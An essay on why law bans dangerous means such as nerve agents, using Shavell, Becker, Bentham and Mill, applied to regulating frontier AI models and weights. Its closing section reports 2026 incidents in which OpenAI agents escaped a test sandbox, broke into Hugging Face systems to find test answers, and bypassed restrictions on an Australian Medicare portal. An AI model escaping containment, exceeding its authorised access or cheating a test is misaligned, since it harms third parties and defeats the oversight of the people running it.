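# Why Legal Systems Ban Dangerous Means Rather Than Harmful Acts, and Whether the Reasons Apply to Frontier AI

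## Banning a thing and banning an act

Criminal law treats poisoning a person and keeping a nerve agent as separate crimes. A poisoner commits murder, or attempted murder if the victim lives, whether the poison was antifreeze or an overdose of heart medicine, and both products stay on sale afterwards. Nerve agents such as sarin disable the body's control of its muscles and kill in tiny doses. In nearly every country, a private person who keeps sarin commits a serious crime, even if they have harmed no one and may not plan to. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bars its members from making, acquiring, keeping or transferring chemical weapons, as well as from using them, and requires each member to impose the same bans on people in its territory.

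A law against poisoning is a *conduct rule*, which forbids or penalises a harmful or dangerous act but leaves people free to hold the means of committing it. A law against keeping sarin is a *means-based prohibition*, a rule against making, holding or transferring a thing because of what someone could do with it, whether or not anyone does. Such a prohibition often applies to individuals through a *possession offence*, the crime of having the forbidden thing under one's control.

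Conduct rules differ in what triggers the penalty. The legal economist Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorts legal methods partly by when the state steps in. A *harm-based sanction* applies only after harm has occurred, like the damages a careless driver owes to the person he hits. An *act-based sanction* applies to a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. Shavell's examples are the punishment for shooting at someone and missing, and the fine for a hotel that operates without sprinklers and never has a fire. Both kinds of sanction leave people able to do the act and rely on a threat to deter them. *Prevention* makes the act impossible, so it works even on people whom no threat would deter. Examples are a fence around a reservoir, a refusal to let a nuclear plant operate, and a police officer taking the gun out of someone's hand.

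Possession offences do not fit neatly into this scheme. In Shavell's basic model, a person chooses a single act, but he remarks that in a fuller model the state might prevent one act (shooting) in response to another (brandishing the gun). Keeping sarin and then releasing it is a similar sequence. The possession offence is an act-based sanction on keeping the sarin, but it is closer to prevention with respect to poisoning, because police who find the sarin take it away.

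Making something a crime does more than set a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains that it also creates powers to arrest, to search, to carry out surveillance, and to use reasonable force against a person who is about to commit the crime. When possession itself is the crime, the police have these powers long before anyone tries to poison somebody. But the rule also catches people who would never have done harm. The entry notes that possessing a gun is not itself harmful and that many owners do it without unreasonable risk to others, so the argument for such an offence has to rest on the effects of banning possession for everyone. Whether that is fair to harmless owners is a separate dispute.

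### When a threat is enough

If threats of punishment always worked, there would be little reason to ban means at all. The American economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when they work in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968). Let *g* be what a person stands to gain from an act, *p* the probability that the state punishes him for it, and *f* the size of the punishment, measured in the same units as the gain. For someone who simply weighs averages, the threat deters the act when

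*p* × *f* ≥ *g*.

Suppose a fraud would bring in 10,000 and the courts punish one fraudster in four. The fine then has to be at least 40,000 to deter it. If the courts punish only one in ten, the fine has to be at least 100,000. Becker's own version uses expected utility instead of plain averages, so it also accounts for attitudes to risk. People who enjoy a gamble respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity.

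Both factors are limited. The probability cannot exceed one and is usually far lower, and Shavell points out that a monetary penalty has little effect on a person with little wealth.

A possession offence changes the sum, and a small extension of Becker's reasoning shows how. Say that a poisoning is worth 100 to the poisoner, that the chance of punishment afterwards is one in five, and that the punishment is as bad for him as losing 300. His expected penalty is 60, so he goes ahead. Now add a ban on holding the poison, with a penalty worth 50 and a one-in-two chance that the police find and seize it before he can use it. Half the time he loses 50 and gains nothing. The other half he gains 100 against an expected penalty of 60, which leaves him 40 ahead. On average he is down by 5, and the attempt no longer pays. In general, with *q* for the chance of early discovery and *s* for the penalty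 for holding, the combined threat deters when

*p* × *f* + *s* × *q* / (1 − *q*) ≥ *g*.

Even with no penalty for possession, the seizures would prevent half of the poisonings, and this part of the effect does not depend on fear of punishment. But the result depends heavily on the police having a one-in-two chance of finding the poison. If they find it only one time in ten, the attempt is worth 31 on average, and the poisoner once again has a reason to try. A collector who would never hurt anyone faces the same risk of discovery and the same penalty, so the rule only makes him worse off.

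### Beccaria, Bentham and Mill

Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese jurist, made one of the best-known objections to banning means in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), two centuries before the economic analysis. He classed laws against carrying arms among the "false ideas of utility", which give up a thousand real advantages to avoid one trifling or imaginary harm, and compared this to taking fire away from people because it burns and water because it drowns. He argued that these laws disarm only people with no inclination to crime, since a man ready to break the law against murder will hardly respect a lesser rule that he can break easily and at little risk. In his view, such laws therefore help robbers and leave honest travellers worse off.

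In terms of the inequality above, Beccaria takes *q* to be close to zero. That was probably right for daggers and pistols in the eighteenth century, because many people made them and they were easy to hide. But his argument assumes that a ban works only on people who choose to obey it. A murderer willing to break the law may still be unable to get the weapon if the ban stops shops from selling it, or if few people could make it in the first place.

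The English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham supplied a theory for the other side. It appears in the *Works of Jeremy Bentham* as "Of Indirect Means of Preventing Crimes", the third part of his *Principles of Penal Law*. He developed these ideas most fully in an essay on "Indirect Legislation", which he never published, according to the *Editors' introduction* to a journal issue about it. Readers came to know his penal theory through an 1802 French compilation of his early drafts. An American admirer later translated the compilation into English as *The Theory of Legislation* (1840), according to the website Classics of Strategy.

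*Bentham's Calculus* (Özel, 2025) sets out the theory that a voluntary act requires inclination, knowledge and power. A person must want to do it, know how to do it, and have the means. Direct legislation forbids the act and uses the fear of punishment to reduce the inclination. Indirect legislation targets the conditions of the crime, for instance by attaching penalties or administrative requirements to *other* acts that make it possible. The branch that matters for nerve agents takes away the physical power to do harm, which prevents a poisoning even if the person still wants to commit it.

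Bentham preferred this approach where it was available, for two reasons. Punishment comes after the harm is done, so whenever the state punishes someone, the threat of punishment has already failed to prevent the offense. Punishment also causes suffering, which a utilitarian has to count against it.

The theory was soon tried in practice. Bentham and the London magistrate Patrick Colquhoun both wanted to reduce theft by controlling the trade in stolen goods. They would make dealing in such goods a separate offence and license people who might deal in them. Bentham drafted the bill behind the Thames river police, a force of 50 officers who watched ships being unloaded, and who licensed and supervised the workers. Colquhoun claimed that the private force that preceded it had produced large savings. Özel is more critical, noting that dock workers had long treated the "sweepings" and "scrapings"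 of cargo as part of their low wages, and that the new controls made criminals of them. A rule aimed at the surroundings of a crime affects everyone who lives in them, a less obvious drawback than the one Beccaria saw.

John Stuart Mill looks for a middle course in chapter V of *On Liberty* (1859), using the sale of poisons as his example. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he argues, the state would be right to ban its manufacture and sale. But people also buy poison for innocent and useful purposes, and any restriction affects both groups of buyers. Specialists now call a thing *dual use* when it has both valuable lawful uses and seriously harmful ones. Mill rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison sometimes impossible to get and always expensive. He accepts a warning label and what Bentham had called "preappointed evidence." Under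 this rule, the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the kind and quantity of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose, and the law may require a witness when there is no prescription.

Signing the register takes an honest buyer a few minutes and puts a poisoner's name on record. In Becker's terms, the register raises *p*, the chance of punishment after the crime, without restricting possession of poison. Mill went no further on principle, because he thought governments were far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, since one can fairly describe almost any freedom as making some offence easier.

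### What there is to possess in AI

The thing to ban is obvious with a nerve agent but harder to identify with AI. A language model is a program that computes its output from a very long list of learned numbers, the *model weights*. To train the model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust these numbers over weeks or months, until the model performs well on a huge body of text and tasks. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. A legal rule can apply at five points between the decision to build such a model and any harm that somebody does with it.

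A rule on training forbids anyone to build a certain kind of model, or requires a license to build one. Licensing is a general ban that the state lifts for those who meet stated conditions. Either rule resembles a ban on manufacture, but a chemist who sets out to make sarin knows what the product will be, whereas a developer learns much of what a model can do by testing it during and after training.

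Holding a model's weights is possession in roughly the ordinary sense. The law could bar everyone except approved companies from having the weights, or could require those who have them to guard them to a set standard. Under such a ban, a thief who copied the file would commit an offence by keeping it, even if he never ran it.

**Giving access through a hosted service.** Most people who use frontier models hold no weights. They send requests over the internet to a model running on machines that the developer owns or rents. A rule at this point binds the provider, who might have to check who the customers are, keep a register as Mill's druggist would, refuse certain requests or close accounts. The customer has no copy of the model for the police to seize. He is like a visitor to a rifle range that keeps the rifles. A law against unauthorised holding of weights would therefore not apply to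 him, even though he has a good deal of what Bentham meant by knowledge and power while his account is open.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. A rule against publishing a model's weights resembles a ban on transfer, except that the publisher offers the model to everybody at once instead of to a particular recipient. Each person who downloads it becomes a holder.

Rules about using a model regulate conduct. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, with or without a model's help. A legislature could also impose act-based sanctions, punishing people for turning a model loose on someone else's network without permission, whether or not a break-in follows.

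Debate about frontier AI tends to concern *dangerous capabilities* more than models as such. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would make severe harm easier, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Some developers and legislators have adopted *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. A ban on a capability is in practice a ban on making, holding or passing on a model that has it, because the capability is a property of the model and nobody can hold, pass on or surrender it separately.

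Sarin is also dangerous because of a property, its toxicity, and the law deals with that property by banning the substance. Society loses very little, because hardly anyone needs sarin for a legitimate purpose. Similarly, Mill's druggist could stop selling strychnine and still sell everything else in the shop. But the weights that enable a model to find a software flaw for an attacker also enable it to find the flaw for the software's owner and to translate the owner's letters, so a ban on the model removes all of these uses.

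A provider of hosted access can keep the model running and refuse requests that use the dangerous capability, so a rule addressed to providers comes fairly close to banning the capability alone. How close depends on how well the refusals work against customers determined to get around them. Someone with the weights on their own machine can often remove the refusals by training the model a little further.

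## When the law should act before harm occurs

Most legal rules take effect only after harm has occurred. A driver pays for the car he has dented and a supplier pays for the goods he failed to deliver, without any official having checked beforehand how careful either was. Intervening before harm occurs is the exception and needs a justification, whether police are seizing a jar of sarin or an AI provider is refusing a dangerous request.

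The usual economic account of the reasons for acting before harm occurs is largely Shavell's. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified enforcement methods by the type of sanction, when enforcement happens and who carries it out. His 2003 chapter compares prevention, act-based sanctions and harm-based sanctions. The best time to intervene depends on who knows more about the danger, how likely and how large a sanction can be, and what each method costs to run.

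### Who knows how dangerous the act is

Suppose someone leaves a live electrical wire exposed. The danger depends on how likely somebody is to step on it, and a distant official may not know that. If he doesn't, he cannot set a sensible fine for leaving wires exposed. A penalty equal to the harm avoids this problem, because an injury is itself evidence of danger, and the person who left the wire there can judge the risk himself. Shavell argues that, in general, the less the state knows compared with the people it regulates, the later it should step in.

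The state sometimes knows more about a danger than the people who create it. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of damages will not make the users careful, and preventing its use may work better. Shavell adds that the state could remove this reason for acting early by telling people about the danger, but that is not always possible or cheap.

Guns raise a different difficulty. Everyone knows what a gun can do, but the state often cannot know which of the people carrying one will threaten somebody. In that case, Shavell says, it may be best to allow carrying and punish only those who brandish a gun in a menacing way. Later in the same chapter, he finds it rational to punish people for carrying certain concealed weapons, though someone with a concealed pocket knife might well face no sanction. The two remarks are compatible because ignorance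 about individuals counts against a ban, but a large enough expected harm can outweigh it. Shavell gives no figure for how large that harm must be.

Brandishing a gun is a convenient act to punish because it often comes before the shot and the person threatened can see it. But someone who has sarin can release it without first displaying it, so a state that waited for a visible threat would often act too late.

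### Punishing the act or punishing the harm

Shavell uses a numerical example to show why a sanction for harm can fail where a sanction for the act succeeds. Suppose an act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so society is better off without the act. Under a harm-based sanction, the person pays only if harm occurs, and he cannot pay more than he owns. If he owns 400, his expected payment is 40, so he goes ahead. The sanction deters him only if he owns at least 500, since 10% of 500 is 50.

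If the state imposes a sanction of 100 every time someone commits the act itself, a person who owns only 50 would lose all of it. That is as much as he would gain, so he has no reason to go ahead. An act-based sanction therefore deters much poorer people, including many who are *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they may cause.

The example assumes that the state catches every act. If the police caught one in four, the sanction would have to rise to 200, and it would deter only people who own at least that much. If they caught one in ten, it would have to rise to 500, the same as the harm-based sanction, and would deter no more people. Early punishment has this advantage only if the act is more likely to be caught than to cause harm that is traced to the culprit.

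Punishing the act also means punishing more people than punishing the harm. Suppose 1,000 people do the act despite the threat, and about 100 of them cause harm. If the state catches everyone, it punishes all 1,000 under an act-based sanction but only about 100 under a harm-based one. With fines this may not matter much, because a fine transfers money, but prison uses up resources for every person inside. According to *Act-Based Sanctions* (Obidzinski, 2016), either type of sanction can produce the right amount of deterrence in the basic model, but this stops being true when offenders have limited assets, dislike risk or can invest in avoidance, or when punishment is costly. Possession offences often carry prison sentences, so the cost of punishment matters a lot for them.

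Another drawback of a ban is that it doesn't encourage people who have already broken it to be careful. A man who keeps a banned pistol commits the same possession offence whether he locks it in a safe or leaves it on the kitchen table. A penalty for harm would give him a reason to store the pistol safely, but the ban only gives him a reason to hide it.

Damages can deter too little even when defendants can pay them. *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law* (Van den Bergh and Visscher, 2008) explains that victims may not sue because they doubt they can prove their case or the claim is not worth the effort. Courts also tend to award too little for losses that are hard to value, such as pain or death. In principle, a court could multiply damages to make up for the injurers who escape, by four if only one in four ever pays. But many countries do not allow this, and higher damages make it more likely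 that a defendant cannot pay. A regulator's fine, by contrast, can exceed the loss.

Most of this theory was developed for accidents, and it does not apply perfectly to deliberate harm such as poisoning. A careless driver spends too little on avoiding harm. Van den Bergh and Visscher point out that someone planning an attack spends resources on causing harm, so his cost of care is in effect negative. This strengthens the case for controlling means. Making a poison more expensive or harder to find makes a poisoning harder to carry out, even if it remains possible, but it would not make a careless person more careful.

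### What it costs to watch people

The cost of prevention varies widely. A fence around a reservoir costs less than guards who patrol the shore looking for polluters. Shavell's example of prevention taken too far is putting a police officer in the passenger seat of every car to stop the driver from speeding. It is far cheaper to let people drive and penalise the bad driving that officers notice or that ends in a crash.

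Waiting for harm leaves courts with fewer cases, because most dangerous behaviour does no damage. Shavell guesses that if courts had to judge every icy pavement and careless turn, whether or not anyone got hurt, they would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they do in ordinary accident law. They would also judge those cases less accurately, because it is harder to tell whether behaviour was dangerous when it did no harm.

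The economist Donald Wittman described the choice in "Prior Regulation versus Post Liability" (1977) as one between monitoring inputs, such as a driver's speed, and monitoring outputs, such as crashes. A dangerous thing is also an input, and is often easier to check than behaviour. Shavell notes that fire regulators concentrate on equipment such as sprinklers, which an inspector can verify in one visit, and mostly don't regulate behaviour such as how safely people use their barbecue grills. A ban on a substance has the same advantage, because an inspector only has to establish whether the substance is present, not how the owner uses it.

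*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on four considerations: inability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, differences in knowledge, and administrative cost. Shavell concluded that existing law broadly follows them. The law mostly handles ordinary accidents, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's garage, through lawsuits, while regulators directly control many hazards to health and the environment. This match is only weak evidence for his theory, because a flexible theory can make almost any existing arrangement look sensible. Shavell called much of the later version of his theory conjectural. He also thought the law should rely less on regulation and more on fines and taxes based on harm, because these do not require officials to work out how everyone ought to behave.

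### Combining early and late intervention

The state rarely has to choose between setting safety rules and imposing liability for harm. A restaurant must install fire exits, and it must also pay if a fire injures its customers. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) worked out how strict the safety rule should be when liability also applies.

In the model, a party spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident. An accident causes harm *h*. Some parties would cause more harm than others, and each knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across all of them. The ideal amount of care for each party minimises the total cost

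*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

Under liability alone, a party takes account only of what it expects to pay. If victims sue with probability *q*, and the party owns *y*, it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the party's assets. It therefore spends too little whenever *q* is below one or *h* is larger than *y*. Regulation avoids this, but the regulator cannot tell the parties apart and has to set one standard for all. The best single standard is the amount of care that suits the average party, which is too much for the safer ones and too little for the more dangerous ones.

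In Shavell's numerical example, parties differ in how much harm their accidents would cause, from $10,000 to $100,000. The ideal spending on care ranges from about $69 for the least dangerous party to about $92 for the most dangerous. If the state relies on regulation alone, the best standard is $86.12. If each party owns $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone does better than this standard, and combining liability with a lower standard of $70 does best. Under that combination, parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend only the required $70, while the rest spend more because they fear a lawsuit. If assets fall to $70,000 and the chance of a lawsuit falls to 65%, the best combined standard rises to $76.

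If assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit to 50%, fear of liability would lead even the most dangerous party to spend only about $80. The standard goes back up to $86.12, and liability doesn't lead anyone to spend more than that.

Shavell then supposes that the regulator knows part of the harm that the parties can only estimate. With the higher assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the combined standard should be $81 if this part is larger than the parties expect. If it is smaller, the parties are already too careful and the state needs no standard.

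The model deals with standards of care, but its logic also applies to bans. A single standard works best when the people it covers are much alike. A ban is an extreme single standard, since it sets the same level, zero, for a chemist and a poisoner. Banning sarin does little damage, but banning heart medicine would do a great deal. If conduct rules already deter most people, the same logic favours a light rule on the means, such as Mill's poison register, over a complete ban.

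Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, victims always sue and firms can always pay, but a firm is liable only if it took less care than the court requires, and it cannot know in advance how much that will be. The firm may escape liability even if it was careless, which weakens its reason to prevent harm, but each extra bit of care also reduces its chance of being found liable. Depending on which effect is stronger, the firm takes too little care or too much. The uncertainty is small for car accidents and large for a new technology, such as genetic engineering, their example. A minimum safety standard can correct too little care, and here too it should normally be lower than it would be without liability.

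Early intervention can also protect lawful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, observe that much regulation applies to large corporations with money and insurance, which the argument about inability to pay explains poorly. They point instead to mistakes by courts. A company with a safe design for a nuclear plant may not build it for fear that a court will wrongly find the design unsafe after an accident. If a regulator examines the design beforehand and approval limits later damages, the company may go ahead. This helps only if regulators can tell safe designs from unsafe ones reasonably well and the plant is worth more to society than to its owner. The argument supports inspection and approval but not an outright ban, which would end the activity that approval is meant to encourage.

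*In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a reply to the law professor Brian Galle, disputes his case for acting early on several points besides inability to pay. One is the concern that people who misjudge risks may respond badly to the threat of a distant penalty. Another is "time inconsistency", the worry that a government that threatens a penalty today will not want to impose it later. The reply also discusses mandatory liability insurance, which would let the state rely on damages even when the injurer has little money of his own.

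### Changing the situation instead of the threat

Fences belong to a larger family of measures that Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, calls structural laws. He contrasts them with "fiat", meaning a command backed by punishment. He imagines a post office that collects outgoing mail in open wicker baskets, from which nosy neighbours steal letters. Under fiat, the police would watch a few baskets, hoping to catch a thief, and the legislature would raise the penalty to make up for those they missed. The real solution is to replace the baskets with steel boxes that have hinged openings.

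A locked mailbox prevents theft in two ways. A thief needs a lockpick or a welding torch, and the time to use it, so the police are more likely to catch him. Cheng calls this Type I structure, and it still depends on a law against theft. The box also stops most people from stealing letters, because they lack the tools and the skill. Cheng calls this Type II structure, and it works without police.

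Cheng argues against relying on fiat partly by disputing a simple reading of Becker's inequality, in which a heavier penalty can always make up for a smaller chance of punishment. He cites research in which a 50% chance of punishment had some deterrent effect but a 10% chance produced almost no compliance, and he argues that harsher penalties cannot make up for the lower chance. If he is right, more people will ignore a badly enforced conduct rule than the inequality predicts.

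His best evidence for structure comes from American income tax. Employers withhold tax from wages, and banks report the interest they pay. According to studies by the tax authority, people comply far more fully on these kinds of income than on income that nobody withholds or reports. This comparison was not an experiment, and wage earners may differ from farmers and shopkeepers in other ways. Still, there is an obvious mechanism, because a government can supervise a limited number of large employers, whose addresses it knows, much more easily than everyone they employ.

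Structural regulation is not always possible. A city that wants people to shovel the snow from their pavements, for example, has no central organisation to regulate instead. Other structural measures would intrude too much on ordinary life. Determined offenders also find ways round existing measures, although Cheng does not think this matters much, since the police can concentrate on the few who do.

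A means-based prohibition usually combines both approaches. The possession offence is fiat, and open to Beccaria's objection that criminals will ignore it. A ban on manufacture or sale is closer to the steel mailbox. But Cheng's argument works best for offences such as speeding and copying music, where stopping the casual majority solves most of the problem. With nerve agents, the danger comes from the determined few, so a ban on sarin is worth little unless it stops a good share of them.

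### A test with numbers

Shavell's theory identifies the considerations that count for and against acting early, but it does not combine them into a rule for bans. The test below does so roughly. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no published source is behind it. Over some period, say a year, a means-based prohibition is worth having when

*N* × *m* × *u* × *H* × *r* × (1 − *s*) > lawful value lost + extra enforcement cost.

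Some of these letters had other meanings earlier. Here they stand for the following:

- *N* is the number of people who would hold the thing if it were legal.
- *m* is the share of them who would misuse it if they had nothing to fear.
- *u* is the share of those would-be misusers whom conduct rules fail to deter.
- *H* is the harm from each misuse.
- *r* is the share of the undeterred misusers whom the ban disarms.
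- *s* is the share of the disarmed who turn to another means and do as much harm with it. This switch is called *substitution*.

Suppose 10,000 people would hold the thing and 10 of them (0.1%) would misuse it. Conduct rules deter half of those 10, which leaves five. A ban disarms 60% of the five, or three people, but 30% of those three find another means, so the ban prevents 2.1 misuses on average. At $10 million each, that avoids $21 million of harm. If the thing is worth $1,000 to each lawful holder, the ban also destroys about $10 million of value, and enforcement costs another $5 million. The ban's net benefit is about $6 million.

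Raising the lawful value to $5,000 a holder reverses the result, and raising the harm to $1 billion reverses it again:

| Lawful value per holder | Harm per misuse | Harm avoided | Total cost of the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 million | $21 million | $15 million | $6 million gain |
| $5,000 | $10 million | $21 million | $55 million | $34 million loss |
| $5,000 | $1 billion | $2.1 billion | $55 million | about $2 billion gain |

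With the original harm of $10 million, the ban stops being worthwhile once the lawful value exceeds $1,600 per holder. With a lawful value of $5,000 per holder, the ban becomes worthwhile once the harm exceeds about $26 million. The lawful value is what honest holders lose by switching to their next best option, so a farmer who can replace a banned insecticide with one nearly as good loses little.

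The third row favors the ban, but that result depends on the share of holders who would misuse the thing, which nobody can observe directly. If one holder in 100,000 would misuse it, instead of one in 1,000, the harm avoided falls back to $21 million, which is again less than the ban costs. This is another form of Shavell's problem of what the state knows. Anyone who proposes a ban because the worst case is terrible still needs some reason to think that the worst case is likely enough to justify it.

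The terms on the left are multiplied together, so a ban that disarms nobody (*r* = 0) avoids no harm, however large *H* is. The averages can also mislead, because the two misusers who keep the banned item may be the most capable of the five, in which case the ban prevents less than 60% of the harm. Passing the test shows only that a ban is better than conduct rules alone. In the second row, a licence that preserved nine-tenths of the lawful value and disarmed as many misusers for the same enforcement cost would turn the $34 million loss into an $11 million gain.

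Each of the usual reasons for banning a means affects a specific term. When acts are hard to detect in time, *u* rises because potential offenders expect to escape punishment. Offenders' inability to pay also raises *u*, at least when the penalty is money. Catastrophic or irreversible harm raises *H*. If only a few suppliers can provide the means, officials can cut off more misusers with less effort, so *r* rises and the enforcement cost falls.

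The factors that limit a ban's usefulness affect the same terms. Good alternatives for wrongdoers raise *s*. Gaps in the definition lower *r* if people can sell an *analogue*, a variant that falls outside the ban's wording but does much the same thing. A definition broad enough to cover every analogue also covers more harmless products, which increases the lawful value lost. Easy copying lowers *r* and makes enforcement more expensive. If the banned product is dual-use, each holder gives up more lawful value.

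Punishing harmless holders who disobey the ban adds another cost. If the courts imprison 100 collectors, and each sentence costs society $50,000, the right-hand side rises by $5 million. In the first row of the table, that would reduce the ban's net benefit to only $1 million.

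## Harmful acts that are hard to detect or trace

The threat of punishment deters only people who think the police might catch them, and a poisoner can escape in several ways. The police may not notice his preparations in time to stop him. A doctor may attribute the death to heart failure, so nobody knows there was a crime. Or the police may know it was murder but never find out who did it.

These failures need different remedies. When the police miss the preparations, they lose the chance to prevent the crime, and no penalty can restore it. When murders go unnoticed or murderers are not identified, punishment is less likely, and the state can try to make up for that with heavier penalties.

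### How large the fine would have to be

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard rule for setting that penalty. If an act causes harm *h*, and the state catches the person responsible with probability *p*, the best fine is

*h* / *p*.

On average, an offender then pays *p* × (*h* / *p*) = *h*, the harm he does. Polinsky and Shavell credit the formula to Bentham.

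If an act does $1 million of harm and has a 1% chance of being detected, the fine has to be $100 million for the average penalty to equal the harm. Hardly anyone has that much. Someone with $200,000 faces an average penalty of at most $2,000 for the same act.

The chance of punishment can be as low as 1% even without especially bad policing, because several steps have to succeed before the state punishes anyone. If victims notice half of all offences, investigators identify the culprit in one in ten of those, and courts punish one in five of the people identified, then 1% of offences lead to punishment.

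The rule does overstate the problem in one respect. It sets the average penalty equal to the harm, so someone who gains more than *h* still goes ahead. That may be acceptable for a factory that emits smoke, but the law is meant to stop poisonings altogether. To do that, as in Becker's inequality, the average penalty only has to match the poisoner's gain. With a 1% chance of punishment, though, a gain of $10,000 still requires a penalty of $1 million. Most people don't own that much either, and someone who kills for revenge or for a cause may value success more than anything a court could take from him.

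Prison extends the range of penalties, but only up to a point. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of the stigma and the brutality, and that people care less about years in the distant future. Doubling a long sentence may therefore deter much less than twice as well, in which case it would not make up for halving the chance of punishment.

While there is still room to raise fines, the state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, which follows Becker, the state raises the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 and cuts the chance of detection from 25% to 10%. The average penalty stays at $1,000, and the state spends less on policing. Once the fine has reached everything the offender owns, the state can't raise it further, so it has to catch more offenders or act before the harm.

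### Whether the thing is easier to find than the misuse

It is tempting to conclude that the law should ban the means whenever a harmful act is hard to detect. But a secret stock of poison is as invisible as a secret plan to use it. What favours a ban, on this ground, is a high value of the ratio

chance of detecting possession ÷ chance of detecting misuse in time to stop it.

Suppose that 100 people are planning poisonings, and that without a ban the police would uncover five of the plots in time. If a ban lets them find 40 of the stocks of poison before use, eight times as many, it is a large improvement. If they find only five stocks, the same number as the plots, the ban stops at most five more poisonings. It may stop none, because the informants who report the stocks may be the same people who would have reported the plots. The ban still helps the police when they find poison but cannot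 prove what it was for.

Banning possession may deter almost nobody even when possession is far more likely to be detected than the harmful act. A detection chance of one in 10,000 is a hundred times higher than one in a million, but it still stops almost nobody. The chance of detecting possession also has to be measured under the ban, because people who keep something openly while it is legal may hide it once it is a crime.

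A nuclear reactor is easy to detect because it needs a large building, fuel, cooling and a trained staff, and satellites can photograph the site. Someone could turn some of its plutonium into a weapon in a much smaller place, out of sight, so it makes sense to control the reactor without waiting for signs of a bomb.

A vial of a dangerous virus fits in a pocket and looks like any other vial in a laboratory freezer. Its misuse is also hard to detect in time, because people fall ill days after they are infected and the first cases may look like a natural outbreak. The chances of detecting possession and of detecting misuse in time are both close to zero, so the difficulty of detecting misuse does not by itself make a ban on private possession effective. The ban has to work in some other way, for instance by making the virus hard to obtain.

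A computer file is even harder to find than a vial, because its owner can encrypt it, rename it and keep copies in several countries. But if he uses it to break into other people's computers, he may leave traces there. The ratio for a file can easily be below one, and then the police would do better to watch the networks under attack than to search for the file. The weights of a large AI model are a partial exception, because running them takes expensive hardware that is harder to hide. But many ordinary businesses own or rent the same hardware.

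### Two break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of two organisations, and both cases provide evidence about detection. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was running both sets of agents internally, without the usual safeguards of its public products, and nobody there had told them to break in.

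The better documented case concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in those systems and login details that other people had left exposed online.

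Hugging Face detected the attack while it was under way. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that the company stopped it two days later, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, and then announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

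On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. Investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI discovered that the attacker was its own agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

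OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to step in. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. It shut down the server and fixed the flaw, but resumed cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

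This part of the account relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. The missed warnings all came before 7 July. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The second break-in went unnoticed for much longer. An OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, it got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public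 and non-public files, but the portal held only aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The Australian government did not notice the incident. OpenAI recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs. The Hugging Face case had partly prompted this review, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff read the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

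About eight weeks passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and four more before it told the victim. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but not the delay in disclosure. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* makes the same distinction about OpenAI's incidents in general, reporting that the company discovered some of them late and chose not to disclose others.

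In the Hugging Face case, people saw warning signs but did not act on them. The victim noticed the harm within days but could not identify the attacker. In the Medicare case, all three kinds of detection failed at first.
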